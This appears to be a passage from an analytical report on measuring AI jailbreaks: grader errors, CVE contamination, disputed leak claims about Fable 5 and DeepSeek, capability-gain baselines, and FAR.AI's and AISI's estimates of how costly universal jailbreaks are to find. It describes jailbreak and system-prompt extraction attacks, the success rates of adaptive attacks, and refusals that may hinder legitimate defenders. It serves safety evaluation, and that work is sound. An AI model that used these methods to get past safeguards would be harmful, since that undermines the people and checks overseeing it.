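Llama 3 looks safer than Llama 2 in the HarmBench result and less safe in the OpenAI result, but the human labels show little difference. OpenAI's classifier receives the answer without the request, and it flagged many refusals simply because they mentioned bombs or weapons. The success rate also depends on the scoring threshold. With one grader that rated harm from 1 to 5, the rate fell from 4.6% to 1.3% when the researchers counted only scores of 5 instead of scores of 3 and above.

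The human labels are a useful reference, but they may be wrong. They came from one person, who accepted steps towards the goal in hacking requests even if the steps would not work. This standard is closer to counting missing refusals than to applying the four tests above. The review also left out papers on the security risks of generated code, so its findings apply to vulnerability information only by analogy.

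Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates can be compared only if both describe the same thing and the grading measures it accurately in each case. They liken breaking the first condition to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

The main example from Chouldechova and colleagues is a study that reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own attack method and 0.31 for a rival. The study counted its own method as successful if the best of 392 answers to a request passed, but allowed the rival only one answer. Chouldechova and colleagues then gave a small Llama 2 model harmful requests with no jailbreak, repeating each one 50 times, and at least one answer passed for 83% of the requests. Repeated attempts alone can thus produce a success rate that could be mistaken for the result of a sophisticated attack.

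Grading errors can break the second condition even if the testers use the same grader throughout. Suppose that a share p of the answers are real successes, and that the grader detects a share d of these and wrongly flags a share f of the rest. On average, the measured rate is then:

measured rate = d × p + f × (1 − p)

In one of the paper's examples, two models have the same true rate of 0.5, and the grader is right about 80% of the answers from each, but the measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. The grader detects 76% of the first model's successes and wrongly flags 16% of its failures. For the second model, it detects 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want researchers to report a grader's errors separately for each model and each attack method.

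False alarms distort results most when real leaks are rare. In an invented example, a red team has 1,000 transcripts, 20 of which contain real leaks. Its grader detects 95% of real leaks and wrongly flags 5% of the other transcripts, so it flags 19 of the 20 leaks and 49 of the 980 harmless transcripts. Only 19 of the 68 flagged transcripts (28%) contain real leaks, and the measured leak rate is 6.8% when the true rate is 2%.

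Reducing the false alarm rate to 1% would leave about ten false reports, so roughly two thirds of the reports would be real. The red team could also ask an expert to read the 68 flagged transcripts instead of all 1,000. That would remove the false reports but would not recover the leak the grader missed.

### Known CVEs in tests of finding

Even when a grader judges an answer correctly, the tester can misread it by thinking the model discovered a flaw when it was remembering a CVE. This matters a lot in a test of safeguards, because a remembered CVE is usually public and a developer may not intend to withhold it. Anthropic wants to control the ability to find unknown flaws.

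In machine learning, "data leakage", also called contamination, means that test material was in the model's training data. It is unrelated to the leaks discussed here. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of research on language models and security, found data leakage in 57% of the papers it considered.

Liang and colleagues had to deal with contamination because their test consists of 72 publicly reported flaws in 12 open-source AI-agent projects. They removed obvious clues, such as CVE numbers and descriptions of the flaws, from the task instructions. For 20 of the flaws, they also renamed functions and variables, deleted comments and moved the relevant file, then confirmed that the program still ran and the known exploit still worked. A model that relied on remembering names or file locations should do much worse on the altered code.

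Over three runs, their system's success rate in identifying the flaw dropped only slightly, from 71.7% on the original code to 68.3% on the altered code. Of the 60 pairs of attempts, 39 succeeded on both versions, four only on the original, two only on the altered code, and 15 on neither. This is fairly good evidence that the system did not depend on surface details, though a test with only 20 flaws could have missed a modest effect.

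As a further control, the full test required a working attack. An outside program, rather than the system itself, checked whether the attack had produced the expected result, such as access to a protected file. Repeating a CVE description would not count as success unless the model could also turn it into an attack on the installed version. The system succeeded in 59.3% of attempts, compared with 38.4% for Codex with the same underlying model.

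Liang and colleagues do not claim that their test is free of contamination, because they could not inspect the training data and a model might remember how a type of flaw is usually exploited even when the names have changed. Other researchers use different controls. *JavaVulBench* (2026) separates CVEs published before a model's training cutoff from later ones. *RealVuln* (2026) includes 120 pieces of safe code that resemble vulnerable code, since remembering that a file contains a flaw does not help a model recognise its safe parts. Amazon's planted flaws served the same purpose.

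*Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026) tested models on 834 samples from the Linux kernel and found no measurable advantage from contamination. In 84% of the samples that looked contaminated, the training material held nothing the model could have used. However, the best model scored only 52.1%, barely above chance, and a test on which every model does so badly is unlikely to show how much contamination helps. The results support checking each test for contamination instead of assuming that it explains every success.

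### Two disputed leaks

In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center, a US government-sponsored body that publishes notices about vulnerabilities, described two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several companies. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) includes a reply from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had been sent an example that apparently showed its model revealing "internal parameters" and a "system prompt". DeepSeek accepted that the example showed a traditional jailbreak, but said that the parameters and prompt were hallucinations, text the model had made up, and that no actual information had leaked.

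If DeepSeek was right, its safeguards failed, but the output does not meet the test of truth. DeepSeek had an obvious interest in making that claim, and it was also the only party that could compare the output with the real system prompt. The published notice contains no evidence that would let an outsider make that comparison. It lists DeepSeek among the services affected by the first jailbreak, but marks the company "Not Affected" beside its statement. No other company with an entry in the notice had supplied a statement.

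Even if DeepSeek was wrong, the output would probably not count as a leak of vulnerability information, because system prompts ordinarily reveal no software flaws. The CERT Coordination Center rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own but warned that attackers could use them to obtain harmful material such as malware.

In the other case, which is separate from Amazon's report, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 shortly after its release. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the hacker published screenshots of answers on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, along with what was supposedly Fable's system prompt.

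Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5. Anyone judging a leak must first establish which model produced the answer. With Fable this is not obvious from the screen, because the system passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. A screenshot from a Fable session may therefore show an answer from the weaker model, which would mean that the classifier had worked. In its account of the reply, SecurityWeek does not say which model produced the disputed answers.

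According to Anthropic, the remaining answers contained only general information that was already public. If so, they fail the test of specificity and probably the test of usefulness. The company also said that the hacker had persuaded the model to continue despite its refusals, but had not bypassed the separate classifiers that guard against the most dangerous uses. It added that a wider review of recent usage had found no sign that anyone had bypassed those safeguards to obtain dangerous content.

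Anthropic concluded that this was not a jailbreak because it uses the word only for techniques that bypass its core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. That definition is too narrow, because training a model to refuse is also a safeguard, and a technique that overcomes it is a jailbreak even if the answers are harmless. Anthropic has a stronger case that the answers were not a leak, but that case depends largely on its own reading of them. An independent expert could settle much of the question by checking which model produced each answer and whether any answer described a real flaw in a particular product.

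## What a leak adds to what attackers already have

An answer can be true, specific and ready to use and still leave an attacker no better off. Capability gain, also called uplift, is the difference between what an attacker achieves with the leaking model and what the same attacker would achieve with the best alternative, called the baseline. The baseline may be a vulnerability scanner, published exploit code, a web search or another AI model. Anthropic defended Fable 5 largely by claiming that other models could give the same answers and that attackers had therefore gained nothing new.

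### Success, time and skill

The simplest measure is a difference in the probability of success:

capability gain = P(success with the leak) − P(success with the best alternative)

Suppose attackers using a jailbroken model break into a test system in 40% of attempts, and similar attackers using the best alternative succeed in 35%. The gain is five percentage points. It would still be five points if the red team reported an attack success rate of 100%, meaning the model answered every request, because that rate measures how often the safeguards failed.

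A comparison of success rates can miss a gain in time. Suppose every attacker succeeds with either tool, but needs 2 hours with the leaking model and 20 hours with the alternative. A tester who checked only whether the alternative works would report no gain from the leak. But if attackers start work when a patch comes out, a company that installs it ten hours later is exposed only to those using the leaking model.

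The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network with the models' safeguards switched off. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both models took control of the target systems in every completed run. A yes-or-no standard would rate them equal, but the median run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168.

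A leak can also reduce the skill an attacker needs. If it lets a novice do a specialist's work, the novice gains a great deal even if the specialist gains nothing. Anthropic mainly asks whether a jailbreak helps experts in the field, and gives less weight to help that only novices would find useful. Any claim about how much a leak helps therefore has to specify the attacker as well as the alternative to the leak.

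### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

What attackers already have changes over time, so the same output can be severe at one date and worthless at another. Anthropic illustrates this with a hypothetical jailbroken model that finds the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021, and assumes that no other tool or model could have found it then. The capability gain is large because the attacker learns of a serious flaw they could not have found otherwise.

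In another version of the example, a present-day model finds Log4Shell exactly as the model did in the 2021 version. The flaw is now well known and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero, and Anthropic would rate this jailbreak as only informational.

Log4Shell became less valuable to attackers mainly because people learned about it. A scanner can recognise a known flaw without being able to discover a new one. If the jailbroken model could find an equally serious unreported flaw, the capability gain might still be large today. The zero capability gain in Anthropic's example applies to one finding, and a tester shouldn't assume it also applies to the model's ability to find flaws.

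The example also takes as given what other tools could find at the time, which people usually dispute. In June 2026 there was no agreed list of what other models could do, so Anthropic had to run its own comparison.

### The replication argument

Anthropic's comparison supports the conclusion that the leak was harmless only if three things are true:

1. Other models can do the same work under the same conditions.
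2. Attackers can use those models as freely and cheaply as the jailbroken one.
3. The jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond the answers that the other models reproduced.

The replication could not establish the last of these, because it covered only the answers in Amazon's report. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model, so a complete bypass of Fable's safeguards would have made attackers much more capable.

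### What the other models had to find

A model that finds a flaw in a few lines of code may be unable to find it in a whole operating system. This difference mattered in a well-known test that Fort describes in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. His company, AISLE, took flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview, isolated the relevant code, and gave it to small, cheap models along with some background on what the code did. AISLE runs its own AI system for finding flaws, so it has an interest in showing that Anthropic's models are not unique.

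All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens. Only one recovered the full explanation of the harder OpenBSD flaw, and another that had done well on FreeBSD labeled the OpenBSD code secure. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports similarly uneven results from Vidoc, where Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the flaw in three out of three runs and GPT-5.4 missed it every time. So even if one model can find a flaw, another at about the same level may not. One capable model is enough to put a flaw within attackers' existing reach, provided they know which model to use.

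Critics objected that AISLE had done the hardest part of the search beforehand. In the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, one commenter compared the models' task to looking for a needle among two pieces of straw instead of in a haystack. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* adds that the models received hints and a description of the flaw to look for. Fort published the transcripts, so readers can check how much help the models had. He acknowledges that the experiments do not show small models can find and exploit such flaws on their own.

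AISLE later replied that its own system had found three more flaws in the FreeBSD codebase after Anthropic had finished searching it. If so, searching a large codebase does not require Mythos. However, Fort's main conclusion is that the value lies in the system around the model, which chooses where to look and checks the results. An attacker who downloads a small model does not get AISLE's system with it. Anthropic likewise expects this surrounding code and tooling to become what distinguishes the most dangerous attackers.

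The objection about isolated code is weaker against Anthropic's replication, because Amazon's researchers had also given Fable code they knew was flawed. Fable therefore had the same kind of advantage as the models Anthropic compared it with. The comparison seems fair for those answers, but it doesn't test which model is better at searching a large codebase.

### False alarms in the baseline

AISLE ran the unpatched and patched versions of the FreeBSD code through six models, three times each, after a reader pointed out that one of the small models still reported a flaw in the patched version. The models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the unpatched code. They also reported one in 12 of the 18 runs on the patched code, where the flaw no longer existed, and only one model was right every time.

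A program that called all code vulnerable would also have scored 18 out of 18 on the unpatched version. If a model had the same false alarm rate across 1,000 functions, only one of which was flawed, it would produce about 666 false reports alongside the real one. The rate would probably be lower on ordinary code, since a patched function closely resembles the flawed original.

If a jailbreak scores lower because an expert has to pick out its useful answers, a fair comparison should score the alternatives the same way. If Fable gave one correct answer and a cheaper model gave the same answer among hundreds of false ones, the leak would save the attacker time even though both models had "found" the flaw. Anthropic's post on the replication gives no false alarm rates, so outsiders can't tell whether this applied to Amazon's flaws.

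### Which models an attacker can use

Several of the models in Anthropic's replication were closed, meaning people can use them only through services the developer controls. The developer can monitor requests, ban users and withdraw the model. An attacker who plans to send thousands of requests has reason to care about these controls, though one who wants a single answer may not.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and alter it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* stresses that a developer cannot recall such a model or keep its safeguards in place. Open-weight models are therefore the part of what attackers already have that is most certain to stay available. How far they trail the best closed models roughly indicates how long a leak from a closed model stays valuable.

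In July 2026 AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged 4 to 7 months behind closed ones. It tested models on 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer attacks against simulated networks. The best open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026. On the short tasks it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated attack of 32 steps it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

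Other estimates are similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate from Lyptus Research, which measured models by how long their tasks would take human experts. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a newer estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that covers GLM-5.2's successor.

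| Estimate | Open-weight models | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Lyptus Research | Open models in general | About 5.7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, so Epoch's estimate puts it at about the level of the best closed models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. AISI had warned that its own estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

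A joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 shows how much that jump could matter. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) gave models 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and asked for working exploits. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 overall, but it never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The strongest closed models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent its attempts.

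A complete bypass of one of those closed models could have raised an attacker's success rate on this test from zero with Kimi K3 to roughly 49%. A bypass that only produced simple demonstrations might have added nothing. These results could support both the administration, whose officials were worried about a complete bypass, and Anthropic, which was describing the more limited kind.

The gap is much smaller on some other tasks. In November 2026 the Israeli company A Security published a test on web applications with planted flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any of the five closed models. All the models worked inside A Security's own system and followed leads it had given them. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому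 сетей*, a Russian-language report, describes a test by the company Vals on simulated corporate networks. In that test, DeepSeek completed 73% of tasks and OpenAI's Daybreak, which only trusted partners can use, completed 81%. Because the gap varies by task, an assessor should set the baseline using the kind of task the leak helps with, rather than a single lag figure.

### Cost and scale

Two models that can do the same work may differ greatly in price, and the leaking model is not always the cheaper one. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28. For such tasks, an attacker with thousands of targets would be better off using DeepSeek's open-weight model even if Opus, a closed model, had no safeguards.

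In A Security's test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.81 per confirmed finding, against $9.54 to $31.85 for the closed models. The open-weight GLM-5.3 cost $10.49, slightly more than the cheapest closed model, so open weights do not guarantee a low price. These figures exclude part of the work, including the initial search for leads.

A low price lets an attacker try more often, which can raise the baseline. Lyptus Research found that with a budget of two million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks that take an expert about 3.1 hours, and with ten million, tasks that take about 10.5 hours. A replication that gives every model the same small number of attempts may therefore underestimate what a determined attacker could do with a cheap model. Fort similarly argues that defenders can find more with many cheap searches than with one expensive search in the wrong place. But more searches also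 produce more false alarms, and a larger budget doesn't help if the task is beyond the model.

### Trials with human attackers

Most of this evidence comes from models working alone. To learn what a person gains, researchers have to compare people with and without the model. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial conducted for AISI at the research organisation RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants worked on security challenges that included three complete attacks. Half had access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had none.

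The differences in how many participants completed a whole attack were generally too small to be statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't significant either. Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, which slowed some of them down, so the trial measured models with working safeguards.

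These results do not rule out that the models helped. With about 78 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two completion rates can reach about 16 points, and it grows when the participants are divided by skill. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI, so smaller gains would be hard to detect on those attacks.

The models in the trial were also out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets a model work through long tasks on a computer. They ran it with Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, whereas human participants had been given eight hours. The total cost was less than $20, and the person running it needed no real security knowledge.

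This re-test of the challenges had no new group of human participants, and in at least one case a model saved time by building on what a different model had already done to the target. Even so, public models of early 2026 offered a large capability gain on these challenges over an unaided novice. They already solved every challenge, so a leak from a stronger model might add nothing there.

Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a larger comparison, a contest run by the training platform Hack The Box in which 120 teams using AI completed more challenges than 958 human-only teams. Teams chose their category, so the stronger competitors may have chosen AI. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes large gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. The RAND trial found limited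 evidence of the opposite, that novices gain more. Who gains more may depend on whether the tool does the work itself or needs an expert to direct it.

None of these studies compares people using a jailbroken model with people using the best available alternative, the comparison that would settle how much a leak adds. AISI's test of the Astra models did not measure help to human attackers either.

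### Each release raises the baseline

The RAND trial used people without AI as its baseline, while Anthropic used other current models. These baselines can give very different results after several releases. If attackers succeed in 10% of attempts without AI, and each of five successive models raises that rate by four points, the fifth model brings it to 30%. That is only four points higher than with the fourth model, but three times the rate without AI.

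Developers can then cite one another's releases, or their own, to excuse the next leak. Five of the eight models that reproduced Fable's exploit demonstration were other Claude models, so Anthropic had helped set the baseline. This did not change the result, because other companies' models had also reproduced the demonstration.

Open-weight releases add to what attackers already have, which changes the baseline for judging any developer's leaks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so capable of finding and exploiting flaws. Once people have downloaded the weights, Z.ai cannot take them back, and other developers can cite their availability when judging how much their own leaks add.

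A current baseline is still right for a developer deciding whether to block a particular answer, because other models will remain available either way. A government assessing whether a series of releases has made attacks easier needs a fixed baseline, such as unaided attackers or the models available on a given date, because a current baseline alone would hide the cumulative change.

### What blocking costs defenders

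Blocking an answer that attackers can get elsewhere may mainly hurt the model's legitimate users. Anthropic argues that if many widely available models can find a flaw, it is better to let Fable find and fix it too.

But defenders can switch models too. If GPT-5.5 gives attackers the same answer as Fable, defenders can also use it to get that answer. The AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend its own networks after first trying US models, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Anyone who claims that blocking hurts defenders more than attackers has to show that defenders find it harder to switch.

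Defenders often lose something when a model refuses to help them, even if other models would give the same answers. A company may forbid its staff to send code to an unfamiliar provider, or a government may ban foreign models. The *Bulletin* warns that such a ban would have left Hugging Face without the model it used. Criminals can ignore these rules. False alarms also waste time, even when the user can switch models. We can't tell how large the loss to defenders is just from knowing that other models give the same answers.

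### Who sets the baseline

In the Fable dispute, Anthropic set the baseline itself. A developer has a reason to choose a high baseline, because that makes its leak look smaller. A government that wants to justify a restriction has the opposite incentive. Neither has to falsify anything, since the result can change with the date, the attacker's skill, the budget or the permitted tools.

AISI and CAISI can better run the comparison because they test open and closed models on the same tasks and can have a closed model's safeguards switched off. Their independence has limits too. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls on Fable 5. Both would have to publish the conditions of the comparison for outsiders to check it.

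The choice also affects what Fable's classifiers are supposed to block, since Anthropic's policy depends on what other models can find. But when a user submits code, nobody yet knows what flaw the model will find or whether a weaker model would have found it. The decision to block therefore rests on a prediction, and every new release by a competitor can change which requests should be blocked.

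## How widely, how reliably and how cheaply a technique works

The harm a jailbreak could do depends partly on the capability gain from one answer. Because an attacker can reuse the jailbreak, it also depends on how many kinds of request the technique works on, how often it works, whether it keeps working over a long task and how hard it is to find.

### Lucky answers, narrow jailbreaks and universal ones

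Models occasionally answer a harmful request without a jailbreak. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), who work with the nonprofit FAR.AI, checked for this before counting the effects of any attack. They put 72 harmful cyber requests to four leading models, ten times each. xAI's Grok 4.5 gave a usable answer to three of the requests at least once, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to one. Claude Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered none. Without this check, someone testing a new jailbreak on GPT-5.6 Sol might easily credit the jailbreak for an answer the model sometimes gives anyway.

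A narrow jailbreak works repeatedly, but only on one kind of request. Judging by the published descriptions, Amazon's technique was narrow, since it got security information out of Fable through requests to repair code. A universal jailbreak, which FAR.AI calls a "reusable key" in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, works on most harmful requests in a domain such as cybersecurity.

FAR.AI defines "most" as three quarters, so a technique counts as universal if it works on at least 54 of the 72 requests in a domain. A technique that worked on 50 would miss the threshold but would still be very useful to an attacker.

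A handful of successes cannot show that a technique is universal. A technique that works on half of all requests will still succeed four times in a row about 6% of the time, and a red team that tries many techniques will see this quite often. Timm and colleagues calculate that a tester needs 103 attempts to reliably tell a technique that works 85% of the time from one that works 75%. Someone would have had to try Amazon's technique on many security tasks, including hard ones, to learn how widely it worked. None of the public accounts describes such a test.

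### Many steps and many attempts

A technique with a high success rate on single requests may rarely give an attacker all the help needed for a longer attack. An attack on a company's network usually takes several steps, such as finding a flaw, writing an exploit and moving from the first machine to others. If an attacker needs the model's help with ten steps, and the technique gets an answer 80% of the time, independently at each step, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

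Repeated attempts make an attack more likely to succeed. If a technique has a 1% chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. In the ten-step attack, allowing up to three attempts at each step raises the chance of completing all ten from 11% to 92%.

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, which they often aren't. A model may always answer 80% of requests and always refuse the other 20%, so repeating a refused request doesn't help. The steps of an attack may also succeed or fail together because they all depend on the same weakness in the safeguards. If a technique works on either every step or none, an attacker with an 80% success rate completes 80% of attacks instead of 11%. A universal jailbreak is dangerous because it can work on every step, which lets an attacker plan a whole attack around it.

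Retrying also gives the developer more chances to notice the attack. If the developer bans an account after 20 attempts, the attacker with the 1% technique has only an 18% chance of succeeding before the ban. The attacker can open another account, but that takes time and may leave traces.

A jailbreak that works in conversation may fail halfway through a long agent task, because safeguards can interrupt the model at any stage. In such a task, the model works by itself for hours, running programs and acting on the results. A jailbreak that keeps working throughout is much more useful to an attacker, because the model also does what a person would do in a conversation, which is to read each answer and decide what to ask next.

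A jailbreak may make a model's answers worse even if the model keeps answering. Timm and colleagues cite earlier research that found this loss of quality, and newer research suggesting that it disappears as models become more capable. If the newer research is right, developers of the strongest models cannot rely on jailbroken answers being worse.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

In July 2026 Timm and colleagues ran the same 1,500 attacks against Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They built the attacks mostly from publicly known methods. Software assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer specified the other 500. The tests covered cyberattacks and four kinds of weapon: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and explosive.

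Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers filtered the attacks in stages. An attack first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of another 24. The researchers used the full set of 72 requests only for attacks that passed both stages. The totals below count an attack once if it reached the three-quarters threshold in at least one domain.

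| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average spend per universal jailbreak, random search | $58 | $278 | none found | none found |
| Estimated cost of a first universal jailbreak in cyber | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

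On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. The expert did not tailor the attacks to any model, so someone working on Grok alone could probably do better. Many of the 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 249 for Gemini share components, so there are fewer separate weaknesses than these counts suggest, and a developer who blocks one component may disable dozens of jailbreaks.

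The automated grading probably understates the totals. On 600 answers that humans also labeled, the graders missed about 24% of the successes and counted 2% of the failures as successes. These errors are too small to explain a difference between hundreds and zero.

Separate safeguards that screen requests before the model answers may explain much of Fable 5's and GPT-5.6 Sol's resistance. When Timm and colleagues sent the requests without any jailbreak, Fable 5's safeguards blocked all of them at this stage. GPT-5.6 Sol's blocked 81% of one set of cyber requests and 94% of another, while Grok's and Gemini's blocked none. But every request in the test was harmful, so the test did not measure how much this resistance hinders legitimate users.

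Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, objected that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because jailbreaks differ in severity. He has a point about the answers, because FAR.AI checked whether they were relevant and detailed enough to act on, but not whether they were accurate or gave an attacker anything new. The objection is weaker for the requests, because two outside experts reviewed each one in the more technical half of the set, and the researchers revised those that had an innocent use. Many of Gemini's answers to such requests would be serious if they were correct.

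FAR.AI has its own interests here. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that it tests models for developers before release. Gleave leads FAR.AI and helped produce the comparison. FAR.AI sent its findings to the companies before publication so that they could correct factual errors.

### What the dollar figures measure

The best-known figures from the comparison, $58 and $278, are averages that FAR.AI calculated by dividing what it spent on random attacks against a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, and the first may cost more than the average. For Grok in the cyber domain, the average was $24, but FAR.AI estimated that a first universal jailbreak would cost $206.

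FAR.AI also overstated the result in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. It wrote that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that worked "across every domain we tested", but the full results contain no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

The estimate for a first success follows an attacker who tests candidate techniques one at a time, with a quick check on eight requests and a longer one for those that pass. Roughly:

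cost = price per attempt × average attempts per candidate × candidates tried

In an invented example, each attempt costs 5 cents, one candidate in 100 is universal, and one in ten passes the quick check. The attacker makes eight attempts on every candidate and another 95 on those that pass, an average of 17.5 attempts per candidate. Finding a universal jailbreak takes about 100 candidates and costs $87.50. Giving every candidate the full 103 attempts would cost $515. Timm and colleagues also correct for candidates that are near-copies of one another, since an attacker who has seen one fail learns little from trying the next. In their results for Gemini in the cyber domain, skipping the quick check raises the estimate from $581 to about $6,200.

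All these prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and they exclude the attacker's own labour, so they are better for ranking models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. An attacker pays to find a jailbreak only once and can then reuse it or pass it on for almost nothing until the developer blocks it.

### The UK institute's tests

AISI has its experts work on one system at a time and often reports how long they needed. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) said that AISI's jailbreak times had risen from ten minutes to seven hours between models released six months apart, though AISI had still broken every system it tested. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, as scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies said that the latest models from different companies might take from half an hour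 to five hours.

Before GPT-5.5's release in April 2026, AISI's experts also developed a universal jailbreak of its cyber safeguards in six hours, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI supplied, including in longer agent tasks. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't check the final ones because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI says the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other external red-team campaigns. This is good evidence that OpenAI fixed those jailbreaks, but weaker evidence that the safeguards would block undiscovered ones.

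In the system card for the next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports using the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. This is about 80 years of work for a single chip. AISI's experts still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to a summary of the card in Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*. These jailbreaks worked on long tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits, apparently without making the model worse at them. Penligent is a security vendor with a reason to stress the danger, but it attributes these findings to OpenAI's card. It also says that OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the attacks that AISI reported.

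According to CNAS, AISI had a jailbreak for Fable 5 working on long agent tasks within days, yet Anthropic said that no red team had found a universal one. Both statements trace back to Anthropic's own documents, so the company presumably did not consider them contradictory.

The statements are most likely about different properties. When AISI extended its jailbreak to long tasks, the jailbreak worked for longer, but not necessarily on more kinds of request. A jailbreak could keep Fable working for hours on one sort of security task and fail on most others. Anthropic may also use "universal" more strictly than OpenAI, which used the word for a jailbreak it had tested only on cyber requests. Either way, "no universal jailbreak" did not mean that Fable had resisted AISI. To judge how close AISI's jailbreak came to being universal, outsiders would need to know which requests it worked on. By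 October 26, 2026, AISI had not published its own post on jailbreak tests of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What a failed search shows

A search that finds nothing gives a lower bound on the effort needed with the methods tried. FAR.AI's figure of $14,200 is such a bound. Timm and colleagues are 95% confident that finding a universal jailbreak, if one exists, would cost at least this much, assuming an attacker searches in the same way.

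The figure depends heavily on how long they searched. If they had tested twice as many attacks and still found nothing, the figure would have roughly doubled without any change in the models. They give the same $14,200 for Grok 4.5 in biology as for Fable 5 in every domain because they found nothing in any of these cases, which does not mean that the safeguards are equally strong.

If none of *n* random trials succeeds, one can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. None of FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks was a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, so the limit is 0.3%. FAR.AI's building blocks can form more than 100 million different attacks, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. If the 1,000 were a fair sample of these, the result would be compatible with hundreds of thousands of universal jailbreaks, though there may be none.

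FAR.AI also left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps changing an attempt based on the target's responses. These may matter most for well-defended models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) covers four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Most attacks failed on both models, and adaptive ones accounted for most of the successes. FAR.AI also lists among its exclusions an automated method, announced by AISI in February 2026, for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

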